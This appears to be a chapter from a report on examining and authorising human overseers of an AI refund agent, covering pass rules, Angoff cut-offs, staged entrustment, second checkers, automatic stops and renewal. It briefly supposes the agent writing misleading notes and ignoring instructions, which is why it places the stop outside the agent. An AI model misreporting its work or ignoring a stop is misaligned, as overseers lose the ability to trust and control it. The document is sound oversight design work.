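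## Setting the pass rule and granting, limiting and renewing authorisation

A company that accepts some misses has to decide which ones and how many. It also has to decide what a successful candidate may do alone and how long that authorisation lasts.

### Combining the results

A compensatory rule counts only the total score, so a strong result in one part can make up for a weak one elsewhere. A conjunctive rule requires the candidate to pass every part. According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable, but medical teachers often believe strongly that a student should pass each paper. Both positions make sense, because a total averages out good and bad luck but can also hide that a candidate cannot do one essential thing.

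The choice of pass rule can make a large difference to how many people pass. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 surgical trainees worked through eight simulated stations. Nine passed on their total score, and all nine still passed when they also had to pass at least half the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight. Requiring a pass at every station would therefore have failed at least six of the seven senior trainees, all of whom passed under the other two rules.

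Many examinations use a mixture of pass rules. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* describes an examination at Michigan State University in which students have to reach a minimum in communication, history-taking and physical examination to pass a case, and have to pass at least four of six cases. Good communication can't make up for a poor physical examination within a case, but a student can fail two cases and still pass the examination.

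For the refund agent, the retailer could require candidates to pass a few critical tasks, such as halting the agent, and to reach a cut-off score for judging individual refunds.

### Expert panels and the Angoff method

The usual way to set a cut-off is the Angoff method. Each judge on a panel imagines a minimally competent candidate and estimates how likely that person is to get each item right. The average of all the estimates becomes the pass mark. Suppose the judges expect a borderline overseer to catch a missing coat 95% of the time, a wrong currency 85%, a duplicate refund 80% and a misleading note from the agent 60%. The cut-off for those four items is

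(95 + 85 + 80 + 60) ÷ 4 = 80%.

The method gives 100% only if every judge expects a borderline candidate to get every item right.

*Insights into the Angoff method* describes a common variant in which judges see one another's estimates and then vote again, which brings the estimates closer together. The judges may still have different candidates in mind. *Angoff anchor statements* argues that staff can't consistently agree on who the borderline candidate is, and that asking what the candidate "should" do can produce different answers from asking what they "would" do. It also cites simulations in which panels of 15 judges, some of them non-experts, gave the most precise cut-offs, though few companies could spare that many people to set the pass mark for one AI system.

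The choice of method can change the result more than the choice of judges. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, applied four methods to a test in which physiotherapy students help a patient move in bed. Nine judges set the Angoff cut-off in a two-hour online meeting, where they also picked out the items essential to safety. For two other methods, the assessors who filled in the checklist also gave each student an overall verdict, and the researchers derived the cut-off from the scores of borderline students or from the point that best separated passes from fails. They then applied every cut-off to the scores of 92 earlier students:

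| Method | Cut-off | Earlier students who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% of all items | 98.9% |
| Patient Safety | 85% of safety items and 66.1% of the rest | 96.7% |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% of all items | 71.7% |
| Borderline group | 86.1% of all items | 60.9% |

The same class could therefore have had one failure or 36, depending on the cut-off. The two strictest cut-offs came from assessors who scored the checklist and gave the verdict at the same time, which Tappan and colleagues acknowledge as a source of bias.

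They preferred the Patient Safety method because the assessors' verdicts followed the students' safety scores more closely than their total scores. Even so, the judges set the safety cut-off at 85%, or 12 of the 14 safety items. These students were about to start their first placement, where they would still have a supervisor. For independent work, a panel can instead use Mastery Angoff, in which judges imagine a well-prepared candidate. In *Procedural Curriculum to Verify Intern Competence Prior to Patient Care*, judges estimated how many well-trained residents could do each step correctly without a supervisor at the bedside. That estimate is closer to what an employer needs to know about an overseer who will work alone.

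Such a panel can arrive at a pass mark of 100%. Pokrajac, Schertzer and colleagues (2020), in *Mastery Learning Ensures Correct Personal Protective Equipment Use in Simulated Clinical Encounters*, tested doctors on putting on and removing protective clothing. Sixteen experts classed 19 of the 21 steps as critical and set a mark of 90.2% for the other two. Because 90.2% of two steps rounds up to both, the pass mark became 21 out of 21. Only 3 of the 117 doctors passed at first, although all had completed the hospital's online training. After a demonstration and no more than 20 minutes of practice, everyone passed.

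This supports a perfect-score requirement for short, fixed procedures that people can practise. The first result understates performance because the online course taught a technique with one pair of gloves and the test required two. The second may overstate it because the doctors took the test straight after practising and the reviewers knew their earlier scores.

When the pass mark is nearly perfect, one doubtful item can also make the difference between passing and failing. An expert panel required emergency doctors to get 26 of 27 steps right when opening a patient's airway through the neck. In *Simulation‐Based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents' Ability to Perform Emergency Cricothyrotomy*, 23 of 56 residents needed further testing after their training. On the first test after training, 29 of the 56 missed the same step, gathering backup equipment, which used up their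 one allowed miss. When half the candidates miss the same item, the company should check its course and its checklist before it fails them.

### Benchmarks from people who do the job well

A company can also measure how well proficient people perform and use the result as the standard. *Benchmark Development for Fundamental Arthroscopic Skills Using a Simulation-Based Training Program* gives an example from keyhole joint surgery. A machine tested knots tied by fifty experienced surgeons, and 22% of the knots failed. The researchers based the benchmark on the better of two groups of surgeons and allowed no more than two failures in five knots. Of the trainees who practised towards that benchmark, 94% met it, and 11% of their knots failed.

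If each knot has a 22% chance of failing, an experienced surgeon ties five good ones in a row only 29% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would have rejected most of the people who set the standard. The retailer can run the same check by giving its best overseers the test before any candidate takes it. If they catch 95% of the seeded errors, a 100% cut-off is not based on how well people do the job.

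The benchmark can also be too low if experienced staff have picked up bad habits, and a new AI system has no experienced overseers to benchmark against. In both cases, the maximum acceptable loss should set the standard, as it does for the time limit in the stop scenarios.

In proficiency-based progression, trainees practise until they reach a benchmark, often in two consecutive trials. *Advancing Simulation-Based Orthopaedic Surgical Skills Training* treats this as evidence of proficiency, but it is weaker evidence when trainees can keep trying until they succeed, so the method is better suited to deciding when someone is ready for the examination. It also takes longer, averaging 12.3 hours compared with 9.8 for courses with a fixed number of repetitions, according to a review of gynaecological surgery courses, *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological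 surgery education*.

### Letting people work alone in stages

Medical schools and hospitals often grant trainees independence gradually. A supervisor rates how far they would trust a trainee with a particular task. The scale in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* has five levels, from no trust at all to working unsupervised. The levels in between include working with a supervisor in the room and working with a supervisor elsewhere who double-checks every finding. Other scales record how much help the supervisor actually gave. According to *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, some scales end with permission to supervise juniors.

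The retailer could adapt these levels to the refund agent:

| Level | What the overseer does | What a qualified colleague does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watches the queue and explains what they would do | Makes every decision |
| Act with a colleague present | Overrides, blocks and halts | Sits beside them and steps in if needed |
| Act with every decision checked | Works at their own desk | Reviews each decision before the 30-minute hold ends |
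| Oversee alone within limits | Handles named refund types on named shifts | Reviews a sample the next day |
| Oversee alone | Handles the whole queue on any shift | Seeds errors and runs drills |

The competency test comes between the third and fourth levels. A new overseer might then start with one agent, refunds up to €200, and daytime shifts when a colleague can answer the phone. Larger refunds would go to someone else's queue automatically, because a busy overseer can easily forget a limit that is only written down. These limits shouldn't apply to the stop control. A trainee who sees the agent running out of control should be able to stop it at once, even if some stops prove unnecessary.

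Gaube and colleagues suggest another way to divide the work, in which one person monitors single outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases, and developers watch how the system behaves over time. An overseer who is good at spotting bad refunds but poor at deciding disputed ones could monitor outputs and pass the disputes to the specialist.

Decisions about entrustment are only moderately reliable. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, trainees and their supervisors gave the same rating on a nine-point scale 32% of the time and came within one point 66% of the time. Trainees usually rated themselves lower than their supervisors did. These figures don't show how often two supervisors would agree. Supervisors don't always trust one another's ratings, though. In a Swedish pilot, *Clinical supervisors’ experience of a first-time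 application of entrustable professional activities*, one supervisor would never let an unfamiliar student see a patient alone, whatever level colleagues had given the student.

*Ward rounds in internal medicine* found no gold standard for deciding when to entrust a task and no clear threshold between levels. *Guidelines*, a review of how teachers observe clinical skills, reports growing evidence that such scales work better than older ones running from "poor" to "excellent". None of this research concerns AI overseers. The retailer could rely less on impressions by recording facts, such as how often the colleague had to step in during the last 200 decisions.

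### What a second overseer adds

Two overseers who each miss 10% of errors would jointly miss only

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

if their misses were independent. Article 14(5) of the AI Act relies on something like this. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The text published by the European Commission allows an exception in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Many of the most consequential identifications could therefore go ahead without a second person.

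Misses aren't fully independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, showed volunteers the same images twice. Complete independence would score 0 on their measure, and always missing the same targets would score 1. The average was 0.20 when the target stood apart and 0.30 when it was in a cluster. If two overseers' misses overlapped to the same degree, they would jointly miss between

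1% + 0.20 × (10% − 1%) = 2.8%

and 3.7% of errors. That is still much better than 10%. But the experiment tested one person looking twice. Two people might overlap less because they search differently, or more because they took the same course and read the same misleading note.

People also make less effort when they share a task. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people check an automated chemical process while doing two other jobs. Those working alone fully checked 112 of 144 cases on average, while those who thought a partner was also checking fully checked 85. Together, the pairs covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If partners had checked as carefully as the people working alone and skipped cases independently, they would have left about 7 cases unchecked instead of 19.

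*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found the same problem with actual failures. People in pairs who expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. When they expected individual feedback, they worked as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. An employer with two overseers should therefore measure each one separately, for example with seeded errors.

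Evidence from actual practice is discouraging. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses almost always did one, but only 1% of the checks were independent. In most cases, the first nurse told the second nurse something that could influence the answer. The required checks made no significant difference to errors, and each took 6.4 minutes. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked by choice, though careful nurses may have made that choice more often.

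*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found nine studies outside healthcare, none of which showed that two people detected errors better than one. Checking independently does seem to help. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs, and independent checks identified misrouted trains more accurately than joint ones.

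For large refunds, the retailer could hide the first overseer's decision until the second has recorded their own. It would be unwise to lower the pass mark just because a second person will also decide, since nothing in this research supports counting on 1%.

### Automatic stops

A backup can also be automatic. Article 14(3) lets providers build oversight measures into a system where technically feasible, which leaves room for automatic stops alongside human control.

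Suppose the refund agent's automatic halt misses 5% of runaway faults and the overseer misses 10%. If these failures were independent, 0.5% of faults would get past both. But the halt acts only above 10 approvals a minute, so it misses a fault that produces 8 bad refunds a minute, and to the overseer that fault looks like a product recall. The fault costs €400 a minute and reaches the €10,000 loss limit after 25 minutes of approvals.

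A second limit based on different information would help. The retailer could pause payments once refunds without a warehouse receipt reach €5,000 in a day. This fault would trigger the pause after about 13 minutes. A real recall might also trigger it if customers didn't have to return the goods, so the retailer would have to accept an occasional needless pause.

The stop has to be outside the agent, for instance in the payment system, so that it works even if the agent ignores instructions. Somebody should test it regularly with artificial approvals. Overseers may watch less closely when they know the stop is there, much as the people with a partner did, which is a reason to keep testing overseers without it.

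### Renewing, suspending and examining

The licensing of nuclear reactor operators is a model for renewal. Under the NRC's long-standing rules, a licence lasts six years, but operators must pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle of up to 24 months. To keep a licence active, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter. An operator who works fewer shifts must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to duty.

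The requirement to keep working protects against fading skills between tests. But a reactor changes slowly, while an AI supplier may replace a model several times a year, so an overseer's authorisation should also depend on what has changed. The retailer might use these triggers:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Six months since the last test | An unannounced stop drill in the training system |
| Twelve months since the last test | The whole test again, with new scenarios |
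| Four weeks without a shift | One shift with a qualified colleague |
| New model, instructions or tools | A colleague reruns the scenarios, and overseers retake any whose signs or timing have changed |
| A moved or renamed control | Every overseer uses it in the training system before their next shift alone |
| A failed stop drill | No shifts alone until the overseer has practised and passed a new version |
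| Four or more misses among 20 seeded errors in a quarter | No shifts alone until the retailer has found the cause and the overseer has passed a new set |

Overseers should be allowed to miss some seeded errors. Out of 20 seeded errors, an overseer who catches 95% on average has a 1.6% chance of missing four or more, while one who catches 80% has a 59% chance. Suspending people after a single miss would take most good overseers off duty at some point in the year. Hunter and colleagues recommend an initial warning, which suits an overseer who misses a wrong answer better than one who cannot stop the system.

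The examiner shouldn't be the trainer, whose course looks bad when a candidate fails, or a manager who needs to fill a shift. Hunter and colleagues expect large organisations to run their own drills and smaller ones to hire specialists. A second examiner can score a sample of recordings without knowing the first result. In the protective clothing study, four reviewers independently scored at least 10% of the doctors to check that they agreed.

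### An illustrative pass rule for the refund agent

The rule below is an illustration, and another company would need its own figures. Suppose a panel of five spends two hours using the Angoff method and sets the cut-off at catching 90% of errors, while the retailer's best overseers catch 95%.

| Part | Content | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judging refunds | 500 outputs, of which 50 are wrong | Catch at least 45 errors and flag no more than 60 of the 450 valid refunds |
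| Critical tasks | Four scenarios: override, intervene, stop after the automatic halt fails, and stop after the stop button fails | Pass all four, with one repeat of any missed scenario after practice |
| False alarms | Two scenarios with suspicious but valid refunds | Halt the agent needlessly in no more than one |

For three months, a successful candidate works within the limits on refund size, shifts and number of agents. Seeded errors continue during that period because errors are much rarer at work than in the test.

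Judging 500 outputs at 15 seconds each takes about two hours, and software can score the results. The six scenarios take about four hours, plus an hour of marking. The retailer should run the judging part first, so that examiners don't spend half a day testing someone who has failed it.

Suppose 100 people apply. Eighty are competent, catching 95% of errors and passing each critical task 97% of the time. The other 20 are weak, managing 80% on both. Everyone flags 10% of valid refunds and halts the agent needlessly in one false alarm out of ten. If the results of the different parts are independent, the retailer would authorise about 75 of the 80 competent applicants and about one of the 20 weak ones. The examination would take about 390 hours of examiners' time and 525 hours of candidates' time, not counting the time spent writing it.

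If the retailer required candidates to catch all 50 seeded errors and changed nothing else, only about six of the 80 competent applicants would pass.
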